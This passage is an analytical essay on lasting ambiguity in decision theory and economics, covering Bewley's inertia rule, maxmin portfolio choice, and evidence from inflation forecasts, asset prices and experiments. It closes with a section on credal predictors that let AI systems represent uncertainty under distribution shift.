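| Likelihood-ratio threshold (Epstein and Schneider) | Statistical error | α and λ̄ | Falls to λ̄ |
| Good-enough forecasts (Ilut and Schneider) | Total volatility | Ambiguous share and cut-off | Limit stays level |
| Multiple of estimation error (Ilut and Saijo) | Estimation error, given the law | η | Levels off if the parameter drifts, vanishes if it is fixed |
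| Entropy set by error rate (Anderson and colleagues) | Length of the record | Acceptable error rate | Falls towards zero |
| Entropy set directly (Leippold and colleagues) | Nothing | The limit | Stays level |
| Fixed interval (Frydman and Tabor) | At most, which past values to include | Both ends | Stays level |

Every rule that leaves some ambiguity about lawless change has a free parameter that sets how much. Data can show that this parameter is too small. For example, if past regimes had pass-through values from 0.05 to 0.30, an interval that ends at 0.25 is too narrow. But an interval that runs to 0.60 is consistent with all of those values. To call it too wide, an economist has to assume that future regimes will resemble past ones, which the Bayesian argument also had to assume.

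## What lasting imprecision does to choice

Whether an agent's range affects what it does depends on its decision rule and, under one rule, on what it already owns. If the agent acted as though the truth lay at the middle of the range, it wouldn't matter that data could never narrow it.

### A ticket on the next ball

Suppose an agent can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the next ball is black. It has already seen a very large number of draws, 60 per cent of them black, and it cares only about expected payoffs because the stakes are so small.

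When all the draws are from the fixed urn, the chance of black is 60 per cent, so the agent buys the ticket for less than 60 cents and declines it for more. The cut-off is also 60 cents for the changing urns if the agent knows that coin tosses decide how many black balls go in, as in the earlier example, because the changes are then ordinary risk.

If the agent knows nothing about how the administrators choose, its credal set for the next draw runs from 0.4 to 0.8, as derived earlier. Under every distribution in the set, buying is better than declining at 39 cents and worse at 81 cents. At 50 cents, buying gains 30 cents on average if the chance of black is 0.8 and loses 10 cents if it is 0.4, so the unanimity rule doesn't rank buying against declining. The same is true of every price between 40 and 80 cents, even after another million draws.

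The agent isn't indifferent at these prices. If it were indifferent between buying and declining at 50 cents, it would buy at 49. But the unanimity rule doesn't rank the options at 49 cents either.

### Gaps that come from beliefs and gaps that come from tastes

People can also fail to rank options because they don't know what they want. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, give the example of someone who can't choose between two insurance policies. This person may not know how likely they are to fall ill, or how much risk they are willing to bear.

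The first problem concerns beliefs, which Bewley's rule represents with many distributions and a single utility function. The second concerns tastes. Robert Aumann proposed a model in 1962 that has a single distribution and a set of utility functions. In it, one option is at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high for every utility function in the set. *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences* (Galaabaatar and Karni, 2013) allows for both many distributions and many utility functions.

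In *Comparative Incompleteness*, Karni and Vierø (2020) show how to measure each kind of gap. They measure a belief gap by comparing a bet on an uncertain event with lotteries that have the same prizes and known odds. With the changing urns, the agent can't rank the ticket against any lottery whose chance of winning is between 40 and 80 per cent. This range doesn't depend on the prizes or on the agent's attitude to risk. They measure a taste gap by comparing a lottery with known odds with sums of money received for certain.

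For small stakes, the belief gap in money is the width of the credal set times the stake, while the taste gap grows with the square of the stake. Suppose a person with $20,000 isn't sure whether their coefficient of risk aversion is 1 or 5, and is offered a ticket that pays $100 with a known 60 per cent chance. The range of sure sums that they can't rank against the ticket is about 24 cents wide, compared with $40 for the belief gap with the changing urns. If the prize is $1,000, the taste gap is about $24 and the belief gap is about $400.

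Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment nevertheless suggests that most gaps in people's preferences come from their tastes. More than 1,300 people compared gambles that depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day on a future date would be a verb. They could skip any comparison they couldn't make, and the researchers used their other answers to predict the choice that determined their pay. In the main sample, 39 per cent said at least once that they couldn't rank two gambles, although this happened in only about 3 per cent of comparisons. The share was 43 per cent among people who were unsure of the probability and 36 per cent among those who were sure. The share was also about the same when the researchers told people the exact odds.

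This is good evidence that the gaps didn't come mainly from beliefs. Uncertainty about risk aversion in the usual sense is also a doubtful explanation, because one gamble paid $2 or $14, and at these stakes the person with $20,000 would have a taste gap of less than a cent. Some subjects may simply have found the comparisons difficult. The event was also much less ambiguous than the changing urns, since subjects saw a month of earlier words. Cettolin and Riedl, in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, designed choices around an ambiguous event and did find patterns that fit Bewley's rule but not models in which people can rank everything.

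What would close a gap in an agent's preferences depends on whether the gap comes from tastes or beliefs. Nielsen and Rigotti point out that information doesn't help someone whose tastes are imprecise. With the changing urns, the gap comes from beliefs, but information about past draws doesn't help either, because the agent would need to know something about the next administrator.

### Why Bewley adds a status quo

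The unanimity rule alone doesn't stop the agent from making foolish trades. The agent might buy the ticket for 75 cents and then sell it for 45, because the rule ranks neither trade against doing nothing. It would then lose 30 cents whatever the colour of the ball.

Bewley avoids this by assuming inertia, meaning that the agent keeps what it has unless a change would raise its expected payoff under every distribution. It then pays at most 40 cents for a ticket and sells one it owns for at least 80. No series of such trades can leave it worse off by its own beliefs.

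Dana and Riedel (2012), in *Intertemporal Equilibria with Knightian Uncertainty*, use a related rule that ranks plans by their worst-case gain over the agent's starting position ω:

value of x = min over p in C of E_p[u(x) − u(ω)].

A maxmin agent instead evaluates its whole position by the worst case. The difference matters if the agent already owns a ticket, but not if it starts with only cash. A maxmin agent that values its ticket at 40 cents will sell it for 45. Under Dana and Riedel's rule, the sale counts as a possible loss of 35 cents, because the ticket might be worth 80.

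| | Most it pays for a ticket | Least it accepts for a ticket it owns | Least it accepts to issue a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single probability of 0.6 | 60 cents | 60 cents | 60 cents |
| Maxmin, range 0.4 to 0.8 | 40 cents | 40 cents | 80 cents |
| Unanimity with inertia, same range | 40 cents | 80 cents | 80 cents |

The difference can determine whether people insure each other. Suppose one person will receive $140 if the next ball is black and $60 if it is white, and another will receive the reverse. Both have logarithmic utility. Their total income is always $200, so they could trade away all uncertainty about their incomes. If both trusted a 60 per cent chance of black, then in a competitive market the first would end up with $108 and the second with $92, whatever the colour.

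If they use the unanimity rule with inertia and the range is 0.4 to 0.8, they don't trade. For each dollar given up if the ball is black, the first person wants at least $1.71 if it is white, because the chance of black might be 0.8. The second offers at most $1.56, because the chance might be only 0.4. Maxmin encourages them to trade. For a small trade, the first would accept as little as 29 cents and the second would offer up to $9.33, because each assumes the highest chance in the range for the colour that leaves them poor.

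Dana and Riedel prove more generally that when total income in a market is certain and ambiguity is low, people can insure fully even with inertia. When ambiguity is above a threshold, there are equilibria in which they still insure against risks with known odds but not against ambiguous events. In the two-person example, trade would become possible once the range narrowed slightly, to about 0.41–0.79. Further draws from a fixed urn would eventually narrow it enough, but with the changing urns trade might never become possible. *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets* also finds that Bewley's rule can leave assets untraded, and that when people do trade, the rule often doesn't determine a single price.

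Inertia is easiest to defend as protection against bad trades, but it makes choices depend on what people happen to own. Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, reverses Bewley's argument. He starts from the observation that people favour what they already have. Under his axioms, they then act as if they would give it up only for something better under every prior in a set. In one version, they use a wide set to decide whether to leave the status quo, and apply maxmin to a narrower set when they have no status quo.

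For example, suppose the wide range for black is 0.4 to 0.8 and the narrow range is 0.5 to 0.7. Someone offered a choice between the ticket and 45 cents takes the ticket, because it is worth at least 50 cents on the narrow range. Someone who already has the 45 cents keeps it, because the ticket might be worth only 40 cents on the wide range.

Ortoleva cites an experiment by Roca and colleagues in which people given an ambiguous bet tended to keep it when offered an unambiguous one. Inertia explains this better than maxmin does. But *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias* reports a preference for the status quo when only one of the two options is ambiguous, and argues that Bewley's model doesn't predict this.

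### An investor who can't learn everything about the premium

Maxmin ranks all options, so it doesn't need a status quo. Epstein and Schneider apply it to an investor who divides wealth between stocks and a safe asset, has logarithmic utility and can trade very often. A Bayesian with a diffuse prior holds a share m/σ² of wealth in stocks, where m is the estimated equity premium (the extra yearly return on stocks) and σ² is the variance of stock returns.

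The maxmin investor allows for an error of λ̄ + bσ/√t in either direction, where t is now the number of years of data. As before, λ̄ covers what the investor expects never to learn and the second term is statistical error. An investor who plans only for the next trade holds

share in stocks = (m − λ̄ − bσ/√t) / σ²

if this is positive, and bets against stocks only if the premium would still be negative after adding the same allowance. If m is closer to zero than λ̄ + bσ/√t, the investor stays out of the market. The data then leave open whether stocks will beat the safe asset.

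The table gives the shares for an estimated premium of 6 per cent, a volatility of 19 per cent and b = 1.96. Shares above 100 per cent mean the investor borrows to buy stocks.

| Years of data | Bayesian | Maxmin, all ambiguity learnable (λ̄ = 0) | Maxmin, lasting range of 2.4 points (λ̄ = 1.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 166% | 0% | 0% |
| 79 | 166% | 50% | 17% |
| Endless | 166% | 166% | 133% |

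The Bayesian holds the same share after five years as after 79, even though the estimate is much less reliable after five. Over a short trading period, uncertainty about the average return adds almost nothing to the variance of the next return (less than 2 per cent with monthly trading and five years of data). A Bayesian log investor who trades continuously would also ignore the estimation error if the premium drifted by a known law and the error never went away. This lasting risk about the premium would affect the investor's holding only through the estimate itself.

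Lasting ambiguity leaves a range of 2.4 points that never closes. This keeps the stock holding 33 percentage points below what it would be if all the ambiguity were learnable, provided the investor holds stocks in both cases. If the estimated premium is below 1.2 per cent, the investor stays out of the market even with an endless record.

Epstein and Schneider also calculate holdings from actual US returns since 1926. When all ambiguity is learnable, the maxmin investor's share in stocks grows from 5.8 per cent of wealth in December 1976 to 59.3 per cent in December 2004. By their formula, about 28 of these 53.5 percentage points come from the smaller statistical error and the rest from a higher estimate of the premium. An investor with the lasting range would have stayed out of stocks in 1976 and held about 26 per cent in 2004.

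A longer horizon can lead the investor to hold stocks despite a negative estimated premium. Suppose five years of data suggest a premium of −15 per cent. An investor who plans only for the next trade stays out, but one with a ten-year horizon puts nearly 30 per cent of wealth into stocks. This investor hopes to profit later by betting against stocks, but high returns would make that opportunity less clear. Owning some stocks now hedges against this, because they pay off when returns are high. A Bayesian with logarithmic utility has no such motive to hedge.

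### Why a little ambiguity costs more than a little risk

A maxmin investor can stay out of stocks completely because ambiguity about an average matters even for very small bets. Ilut and Schneider explain this by expanding utility around a sure level of consumption c. If the agent adds a bet of size a > 0 with payoff f, its utility changes by approximately

a u′(c) E_p[f] + ½ a² u″(c) E_p[f²],

where p is the worst distribution in the credal set for that bet. For a fair bet with known odds, E_p[f] is zero and only the second term is left. It is negative if the agent is risk-averse, but it shrinks with the square of the bet. With an ambiguous average, the agent can fear a loss whether it takes the bet or the opposite side. The first term is then negative in both cases, and it shrinks only in proportion to the bet.

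For example, suppose an agent with logarithmic utility has $100 and can buy tickets for 60 cents each that pay $1 if black comes up. If it is confident that the chance of black is 60 per cent, the risk costs it about 12 cents for ten tickets and only about 0.12 cents for one. If it can only place the chance between 40 and 80 per cent, ambiguity costs another $2 for ten tickets and 20 cents for one. Selling tickets at 60 cents costs the same, because the chance of black might be as high as 80 per cent.

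A Bayesian therefore buys at least a few tickets whenever the price is even slightly below 60 cents, while the maxmin agent buys none until the price is below 40. Once a maxmin investor holds stocks, it adjusts its holding exactly as much as the Bayesian does when the estimated premium changes. It differs most from a Bayesian when it has no position, and otherwise behaves like a Bayesian with a lower estimate of the premium.

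This effect requires ambiguity about the average. If the bet were fair under every distribution and only its variance differed, the first term would be zero. The effect also depends on the maxmin rule. Under Hansen and Sargent's penalty, fear of unnamed errors hardly matters at small stakes, so an agent with only that fear would make some very small bets that a maxmin agent refuses.

### Whether a Bayesian could make the same choices

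Epstein and Schneider accept that some prior would lead a Bayesian to choose any one of these holdings, and they show that a normal prior can match their investor's holdings at any two dates. To hold 5.8 per cent in 1976 and 59.3 per cent in 2004, a Bayesian must start in 1926 with a prior for the premium that has a mean of −6.41 per cent a year and a standard deviation of 0.88 per cent. They describe this Bayesian as practically convinced that the premium is always negative.

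The standard deviation seems to be on the wrong scale. At 0.88 per cent a year, the prior would carry as much weight as 466 years of returns, and the Bayesian would still be betting against stocks in 2004. The holdings are roughly right if 0.88 is a monthly figure multiplied by √12, which is how economists annualise the volatility of returns. Uncertainty about an average return must be multiplied by 12 instead, which gives about 3 per cent. The prior then has the weight of 39 years of bad returns and leaves about a 2 per cent chance of a positive premium. This is still very pessimistic, but less dogmatic than Epstein and Schneider suggest.

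Even so, the Bayesian with this prior matches the maxmin investor poorly at other dates. That Bayesian bets against stocks in every year before 1963, while the maxmin investor has more than 20 per cent of wealth in stocks in the early 1960s. A Bayesian could choose a new prior for each date, but would then no longer be learning by Bayes' rule. A different family of priors might do better, since Epstein and Schneider tried only normal ones. Higher risk aversion doesn't help much. A Bayesian with a risk-aversion coefficient of 5 holds a more ordinary share of stocks, but that share changes little over the decades.

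A clearer difference is the range of prices at which an agent neither buys nor issues tickets. A Bayesian that trades without cost has only one cut-off price, whatever its prior. But if every trade cost 20 cents a ticket, a Bayesian with a cut-off of 60 cents would also do nothing between 40 and 80. One could tell the two agents apart by offering tickets with known odds at the same trading cost. The range would remain if costs caused it and disappear if ambiguity did.

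*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) looks for such differences in portfolio choices people made when some of the odds were unknown. Many choices fit a set of priors but not a single uniform prior. The corresponding gap is modest for most people when the odds are known. The paper concludes that expected utility with a single subjective prior can't account for the pattern. This is evidence against the Bayesian model as a description of how people choose, although a Bayesian can still say that people would do better with a single prior.

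## What forecasts, markets and experiments show

An experimenter can offer the same person bets with known and unknown odds and compare the choices. Outside the laboratory, economists mostly have to use records of forecasts, output and prices to infer how people think about change. One of the longest records is of inflation forecasts, which the Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected in the United States every quarter since 1968.

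### Breaks in inflation and in forecasts of it

Frydman and Tabor fit one equation to US inflation and to the survey forecasts. Each quarter's value equals a constant, plus a share ρ of the previous quarter's value, plus a random shock. They first keep ρ and the constant fixed from 1969 to early 2022, then use a search algorithm to look for dates when either shifts.

With fixed parameters, ρ, which measures the persistence of inflation, is 0.895, so about half of any departure from the usual level remains after six quarters. But the equation's errors fail all four standard tests that Frydman and Tabor apply. Once they allow for shifts, the errors pass all four, and ρ is only 0.525 from 1975 to early 2020. Changes in the usual level of inflation look like persistence if the equation doesn't allow for them.

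This is good evidence against an unchanging process of this simple kind, but it doesn't show that the changes follow no law. Frydman and Tabor describe the shifts as nonrecurring, yet their estimates for 1975–76 and 1981–82 are almost the same. In both periods ρ is 0.525, and the constants are 2.33 and 2.44, with standard errors above 0.4. The usual level of inflation was therefore about 4.9 per cent in the first period and 5.1 per cent in the second. A Bayesian could treat the two periods as the same regime occurring twice.

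Some estimated regimes last only one quarter, such as the third quarter of 1974 and the first quarter of 2007. An equation with a separate parameter for one quarter can match that quarter exactly, so such a break is hard to distinguish from one unusually large shock.

The forecasts provide a more direct test. Under the Knight–Muth hypothesis, they should shift roughly when inflation does, fluctuate around a similar level and have the same ρ. The first two predictions hold fairly well. Most shifts in both series came in the 1970s and early 1980s. Since 1991 the forecasts have fluctuated around 2.1 per cent, while inflation fluctuated around 2.5 per cent until 2006 and 1.7 per cent after that.

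The third prediction fits the data poorly. Since 1988 ρ has been 0.833 for the forecasts, while for inflation it was 0.525 until 2020. The difference is almost five standard errors if the two estimates are independent, though Frydman and Tabor call it slight. A Bayesian who tracks a drifting level would produce a gap in this direction, because averaging out the noise in inflation makes forecasts smoother than inflation. This part of the evidence therefore favours a single prior over the simplest Knight–Muth model, although a version of that model with noise in inflation might fit as well.

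### Forecast errors that come and go

If forecasters know a fixed process and use all the information they have, nothing they know when they make a forecast should predict its error. Survey forecasts have failed this test for decades. Tabor, in the newsletter *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026), cites a 1984 paper in which Victor Zarnowitz found that about 70 per cent of individual inflation forecasts failed a test for bias.

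Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko introduced the standard modern test in 2015:

forecast error = a + b × forecast revision + noise.

The error is actual inflation minus the forecast, and the revision is the latest change in the forecast. If b is positive, forecasters under-react, so when they raise their average forecast by one point, inflation tends to exceed the new forecast by b points. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a positive b and attributed it to noisy information. If noise leads forecasters to move only a share G of the way towards the news, then b = (1 − G)/G. If the amount of noise relative to the news is constant, b is constant too.

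Frydman and Tabor tested in 2025 whether b is constant. They estimated it at 1.117 for the 1970s and 0.072 for 1980–2019, according to Tabor's summary, *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* If the noisy-information account is right, forecasters moved 47 per cent of the way towards the news in the 1970s and 93 per cent of the way in 1980–2019.

These two estimates don't establish that b changed. Their standard errors are 0.595 and 0.139, so the estimates differ by only about 1.7 standard errors. Frydman and Tabor also used an algorithm to search for breaks, and found that b was significantly positive only from the second quarter of 1972 to the first quarter of 1974.

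In *Professional forecasters do not commit timeless errors* (2026), the economist Joshua Stillwagon applied a different break test to the same survey for 1969–2016. According to *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch*, Stillwagon found under-reaction in the average forecast only after 1999. In earlier periods, forecast revisions didn't predict errors, but the forecasts had a bias that varied between periods.

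Both studies find that the relationship is unstable, but they place the under-reaction almost three decades apart, which may be because their samples and methods differ. Still, if economists with the whole record can't agree on when the pattern held, someone watching the changes as they happen has little hope of learning the law of change from these data.

For individual forecasters, however, Stillwagon finds that b is negative in every period once breaks are allowed for, which means that they revise their forecasts too far. A lasting tendency to over-react would produce this result even if its size varied, although Tabor presents the paper as evidence against explanations based on a constant bias. The evidence against a constant bias is stronger in Frydman and Stillwagon (2021), *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*. They estimated b separately for 24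 forecasters and found instability that contradicted all eight accounts of expectations they tested.

A pattern in past errors also doesn't prove that forecasters missed something they could have used. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, found that regressions like this one often could not have improved forecasts at the time, because the relationships seemed unstable and predicted new errors poorly. A bias in interest rate forecasts was a notable exception.

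Unstable errors are therefore evidence against a fixed process with a fixed bias, but a Bayesian who knows the law of change can make them too. Tabor acknowledges a version of this argument by Ina Hajdini and André Kurmann, whose forecasters know the odds of switching between recurring regimes. With the switching machine, for example, an agent who knows that the success rate was 0.9 at the last attempt forecasts 0.88 for the next. The agent's forecasts are on average 0.02 too low while the rate stays at 0.9 and 0.02 too high while it stays at 0.5. A researcher who later splits the record at the switches will find a bias that changes sign, although the agent made the best possible forecast every time.

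Frydman and Tabor reply that actual regimes don't recur. Their own estimates for 1975–76 and 1981–82 make that hard to establish.

### Central banks that expect inflation to return to target

*The Bias of the ECB Inflation Projections* (Granziera, Jalasjoki and Paloviita, 2025) examines the European Central Bank's inflation forecasts from 1999 to 2023. The authors find no statistically significant bias at any single horizon over the whole period. They then let the bias depend on whether inflation was above a threshold when the bank made its forecast, and estimate the threshold from the data.

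The estimated threshold is 1.8 per cent, which matches other studies' estimates of the bank's unofficial target before 2021. When inflation was above the threshold, the forecasts were too low, by 0.10 percentage points one quarter ahead and 0.37 points four quarters ahead. The bank expected inflation to fall back to target sooner than it did. When inflation was below the threshold, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, but not significantly so.

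Granziera and colleagues leave out the largest errors, so the inflation surge of 2021–22 doesn't explain their result. However, the result loses significance if they set the inflation threshold at 1.85 or 1.9 per cent rather than 1.7 or 1.75. A bias that depended on high inflation should not be so sensitive to a change of 0.05 points.

Granziera and colleagues find that wrong assumptions about oil prices, interest rates and the exchange rate explain only part of the bias. Several standard forecasting models make the opposite mistake and predict too slow a return to normal, whereas a constant forecast of 1.8 per cent produces a bias similar to the bank's. They suggest that the bank may publish forecasts that help to keep the public's expectations near the target. If so, the bias is weak evidence of what its staff believe.

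Tabor counts this study as evidence that forecast errors shift in ways that no constant bias can explain, but a single threshold with a fixed bias on each side is itself a constant rule. If it were reliable, the bank could correct its four-quarter forecasts by adding about 0.4 points whenever inflation was above 1.8 per cent. The finding counts against the view that the bank had already learned the right law and reported its beliefs frankly. A bank that feared high inflation most and published its worst case would show the opposite bias. The finding could reflect either a flawed model or lasting ambiguity that the bank handles in some other way.

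Tabor's newsletter takes two further cases from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank. In 2023 and 2024, the bank consistently forecast lower inflation for 2025 than occurred. Tabor argues that a model with fixed parameters produces a run of errors in one direction after the economy has changed. But forecasts of the same year aren't independent tests, since one surprise in 2025 would make all the earlier forecasts miss in the same direction.

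The inflation surge of 2021–22 is stronger evidence, because nearly every major central bank underpredicted it by a wide margin for many quarters. In an official evaluation of the Riksbank, Morten Ravn and Carolyn Wilkins trace part of its failure to its main model, in which a change in the exchange rate always affects prices to the same degree. They cite estimates that this effect is 17.4 per cent when inflation is high and 6.9 per cent when it is low. This supports Hansen and Sargent's concern about misspecification. A richer model could include both figures, so the failure isn't evidence that change is lawless.

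### Confidence and the business cycle

Forecast errors can show what people expected but not how confident they were. Ilut and Schneider measure confidence by the spread of survey forecasts of economic growth. They take more disagreement among forecasters as a sign that people consider a wider range of future productivity plausible.

In the version published in 2014, Ilut and Schneider use US data for 1985–2011 to estimate that shocks to productivity and confidence together explain about two thirds of business-cycle movements in the main aggregates. Confidence shocks account for about 70 per cent of this share, or a little under half of all the movements.

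If the model is right, ambiguity is a major cause of recessions. The result also helps distinguish a loss of confidence from accurate bad news about productivity, after which productivity should fall. Ilut and Schneider describe a loss of confidence as working like "unrealized" bad news, which makes people cut back without any later fall in productivity. But a Bayesian who was wrongly pessimistic would also cut back, so the evidence for ambiguity depends on whether the spread of forecasts measures confidence.

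A structural break can also widen the spread of forecasts for a while without any ambiguity. Suppose two Bayesians each use a single distribution to track a drifting level, but have different priors about how fast it drifts, so that one gives each new observation a weight of 0.095 and the other 0.18. While the level stays at 0, their estimates are the same on average. If the level jumps to 2, their average estimates after five observations are 0.79 and 1.26. After forty observations, they differ by less than 0.04.

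The estimated model of the economy provides good evidence that output falls when forecasters disagree more, but weaker evidence about why they disagree. The evidence about why would be stronger if the survey also asked forecasters for a range of probabilities they considered reasonable.

### Share prices with and without ambiguity aversion

Gallant and colleagues test whether aversion to not knowing the current regime helps explain share prices. They use annual US data for 1941–2015 and estimate three models, each with and without this aversion. The first is Ju and Miao's model, in which average consumption growth switches between two hidden regimes. The second lets the volatility of growth switch as well. In the third, average growth drifts instead of switching, and volatility also varies.

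The table compares the models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower values are better. The last two columns give the average and volatility of the extra return on shares that each model generates.

| Model | Aversion to regime uncertainty | BIC | Average extra return | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ju and Miao | yes | 831 | 5.8% | 18.4% |
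| Ju and Miao | no | 814 | 2.9% | 40.5% |
| With switching volatility | yes | 746 | 6.4% | 22.8% |
| With switching volatility | no | 769 | 4.6% | 16.0% |
| Drifting growth | yes | 760 | 7.8% | 21.1% |
| Drifting growth | no | 816 | 4.3% | 17.6% |
| US data | | | 5.3% | 17.8% |

Ju and Miao's model has the worst BIC of the six, worse than the version without ambiguity aversion. Yet Gallant and colleagues find that it comes closest to the average returns and volatilities in the data. When volatility can also change, models with ambiguity aversion have a much better BIC than those without it. Whether the data favour ambiguity aversion therefore depends on what else the model allows to change.

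The ranking is also based on imperfect fits. Ju and Miao's model becomes the version without ambiguity aversion when its two aversion parameters are equal. With one more parameter, it should fit at least as well before the BIC penalty, but its log likelihood is lower, at −392 compared with −385. Gallant and colleagues report the best fit found during a random search guided by priors on the parameters, so either the search must have missed better values or the priors must have kept it away from them. When volatility switches, the model with ambiguity aversion has an advantage of about 13 log points, which is larger than this discrepancy of 7 but not by enough to ignore the problem.

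The estimated law of change rests on very little direct evidence. In the estimated Ju–Miao model, the good regime has about a 0.4 per cent chance of ending each year, so it lasts 250 years on average. In the bad regime, consumption then falls by an average of 3.9 per cent a year for about six years. Gallant and colleagues acknowledge that such a collapse would rarely appear in the data. Much of the information about it must therefore come from share prices rather than observed switches. If investors feared something else, such as a change that the model doesn't include, the effect of that fear on share prices could be attributed to the bad regime.

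None of the six models contains a credal set, so the study can compare two attitudes to a known law of change, but it cannot compare a single prior with lasting ambiguity. Gallant and colleagues cite a closer test by Daehee Jeong, Hwagyun Kim and Joon Park, who estimated a model with multiple priors in 2015 and found that investors demand a sizeable premium for ambiguity. But their estimates imply that people are extremely willing to shift consumption from one year to another, with an elasticity above 10, compared with about 1.2 to 2.4 in the models of Gallant and colleagues.

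### Why aggregate data can't settle the question

A Bayesian and an agent with lasting ambiguity can produce exactly the same forecasts. In the earlier example, a drifting level receives unknown pushes of up to a in either direction. An agent who always fears a low level plans for the path on which every push is −a. If each new observation has a weight of 0.095, the agent's worst-case estimate is 9.5a below the middle of its range of estimates. A Bayesian who was sure that the level falls by a every period, apart from its random steps, would report the same estimate after every observation, so nobody could tell the two apart from their estimates, however long the record.

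If *a* changes over time, the matching Bayesian has to change their expected push by the same amount. An economist would probably call this news or a change in sentiment. The match is less convincing over a long period, because a Bayesian with any doubt about the pushes would eventually notice that the level wasn't falling. But a Bayesian who expected a rare collapse, like the one in the estimated Ju–Miao model, could remain pessimistic for a century without seeing evidence against it.

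Averaging over many people makes the problem worse. A group's average forecast can respond slowly to a break even if each member responds quickly once they notice it, because they notice it at different times. To tell the two kinds of agent apart, researchers need to see how the same or similar people value both sides of one event, as with the two bets on the lawless machine. A share index or an average inflation forecast gives only one number for each date, so it can't show both values.

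### People who learn while the odds change

In a laboratory, the researcher chooses the rule that governs change and how much of it to explain to participants. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Cade Massey and George Wu (2005) showed people a series of red and blue balls drawn from an urn that might be replaced at some point by one with more blue balls. People knew the contents of both urns and the chance of a switch. After each ball, they estimated the probability that a switch had already happened.

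How much one blue ball should change this estimate depends on the setting. If the first urn is 60 per cent red, the second is 60 per cent blue and the prior chance of a switch is 2 per cent, one blue ball raises that chance to only 3 per cent. If the urns are 90 per cent red and 90 per cent blue and the prior chance is 20 per cent, one blue ball raises it to 69 per cent. Massey and Wu found that people paid too much attention to the balls and too little to these differences. They over-reacted when switches were rare and each ball was weak evidence, and under-reacted when switches were common and each ball was strong evidence.

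People in this experiment therefore didn't track change exactly as Bayes' rule requires, even when they knew the law governing the changes. But the experiment doesn't test for ambiguity, because they had all the odds they needed. They might have made errors because the calculation was difficult.

In *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty* (2011), Élise Payzan-LeNestour and Peter Bossaerts used a harder task, a bandit with six arms whose odds jumped without notice. Bayesian learning described people's choices better than simple reinforcement learning, in which people favour whatever has paid well, but only when the instructions explained how the task worked. Questionnaires afterwards showed that participants who were told less hadn't realised that the odds jumped.

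The difference between the two groups matters to the dispute over whether agents can learn the law of change. People could behave roughly like Bayesians when given the right model, but didn't discover it from their own results. This is evidence only about people's abilities in one short task. A better learner might have noticed the jumps in the same data.

Participants also tended to avoid arms whose odds they were least sure of. A Bayesian who plans ahead has a reason to try such arms, since one may turn out to be the best, so the avoidance suggests an aversion to ambiguity. It doesn't show whether that ambiguity would last, because people could avoid an unfamiliar arm in either case.

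Neither experiment compares a fixed ambiguous urn with a changing one after people have seen many draws from each. The five-ball urns described earlier would allow such a test. Suppose 60 per cent of a long series of draws was black in both cases. The experimenter could then ask people what known chance of winning would be as good to them as a bet on black, and then ask the same about white. A Bayesian's two answers should add up to 100 per cent for either kind of urn, whatever the prior. For Epstein and Schneider's agent, they should add up to 100 per cent for the fixed urn but only 60 per cent for the changing one (40 for black and 20 for white).

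The experimenter would also need a third case, in which people know that coin tosses decide the contents of each new urn. If their answers fell short of 100 per cent there too, they might dislike changing urns for some other reason, such as the effort of thinking about them. Ideally, the experimenter would randomly assign some people to be asked about black and others about white. If the same person faced both bets and a coin toss decided which one counted, the toss could cancel the ambiguity that the experiment is meant to measure.

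## What follows for AI agents when data, operators or preferences change

The people in these experiments knew they wanted to win the prize from a draw. An AI agent often has to learn what its operator wants, and both the operator's wishes and the agent's data can change after training. Engineers call it distribution shift when the data a system receives in use differ from its training data.

### Predictions that come as sets

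An ordinary image classifier outputs one probability distribution over the labels, even for an image unlike anything in its training data. A credal predictor outputs a set of distributions, called a credal set, usually as a lower and an upper probability for each label. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) describes a credal predictor that compares each new image with the training images. A neural network converts every image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar numbers. Each training image gets a weight between 0 and 1 based on its similarity to the new one. The sum of these weights is the evidence e, and each label's weighted share is the best estimate p̂ of its probability.

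The predictor keeps every distribution p that makes the nearby labels at least α times as likely as p̂ does, which is the test that Epstein and Schneider's agent applies to its theories. It amounts to

KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ ln(1/α) / e,

where KL is relative entropy, so the set grows as the evidence shrinks. Suppose α is 0.1 and the best estimate gives a 90 per cent chance that a cell is healthy. If the evidence is worth 100 images, the chance can lie anywhere from 82 to 95 per cent. If it is worth only five, the chance can be anything from 45 to almost 100 per cent.

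Löhr and colleagues trained a network on clean images of blood cells and tested it on increasingly corrupted ones. Accuracy fell sharply. Credal predictors express uncertainty as a set of probability distributions, with a larger set meaning more uncertainty. The sets from rival predictors grew only slightly, while those from the new method grew much more. Most of the rivals measure uncertainty by how much the predictions of several models differ, but models trained on the same data can make similar predictions about an image that none of them can classify reliably.

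The best competing methods were nearly as good as the new method at telling familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones. Given one of each, they assigned more uncertainty to the unfamiliar one 92 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for the new method. To succeed at this task, a method only has to give a slightly wider range for the unfamiliar image, but a doctor who relies on that range needs its width to be about right.

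In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) tested a network that assigns probability to groups of labels as well as to single labels, and that also yields a credal set. The sets were narrow for photographs like those in the training data and varied much more for pictures of house numbers and landscapes. When Manchingal rotated a handwritten 3, the network's uncertainty stayed low up to about 30 degrees in either direction and was high beyond that.

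Wide sets can also prevent accidents. In another test by Löhr and colleagues, an agent plans a drive from a fixed record of past trips. A short route crosses three hazardous squares, each with a crash risk of roughly 10 per cent, so about 27 per cent of drives along it end in a crash. If the record contains five visits to a square, there is a 59 per cent chance that none of them ended in a crash, in which case an agent that relies on its best estimate treats the square as safe. The credal agent took a longer route and never crashed. It took the longer route even when it had plenty of data, because its decision rule gives extra weight to the worst outcomes even when their probabilities are known.

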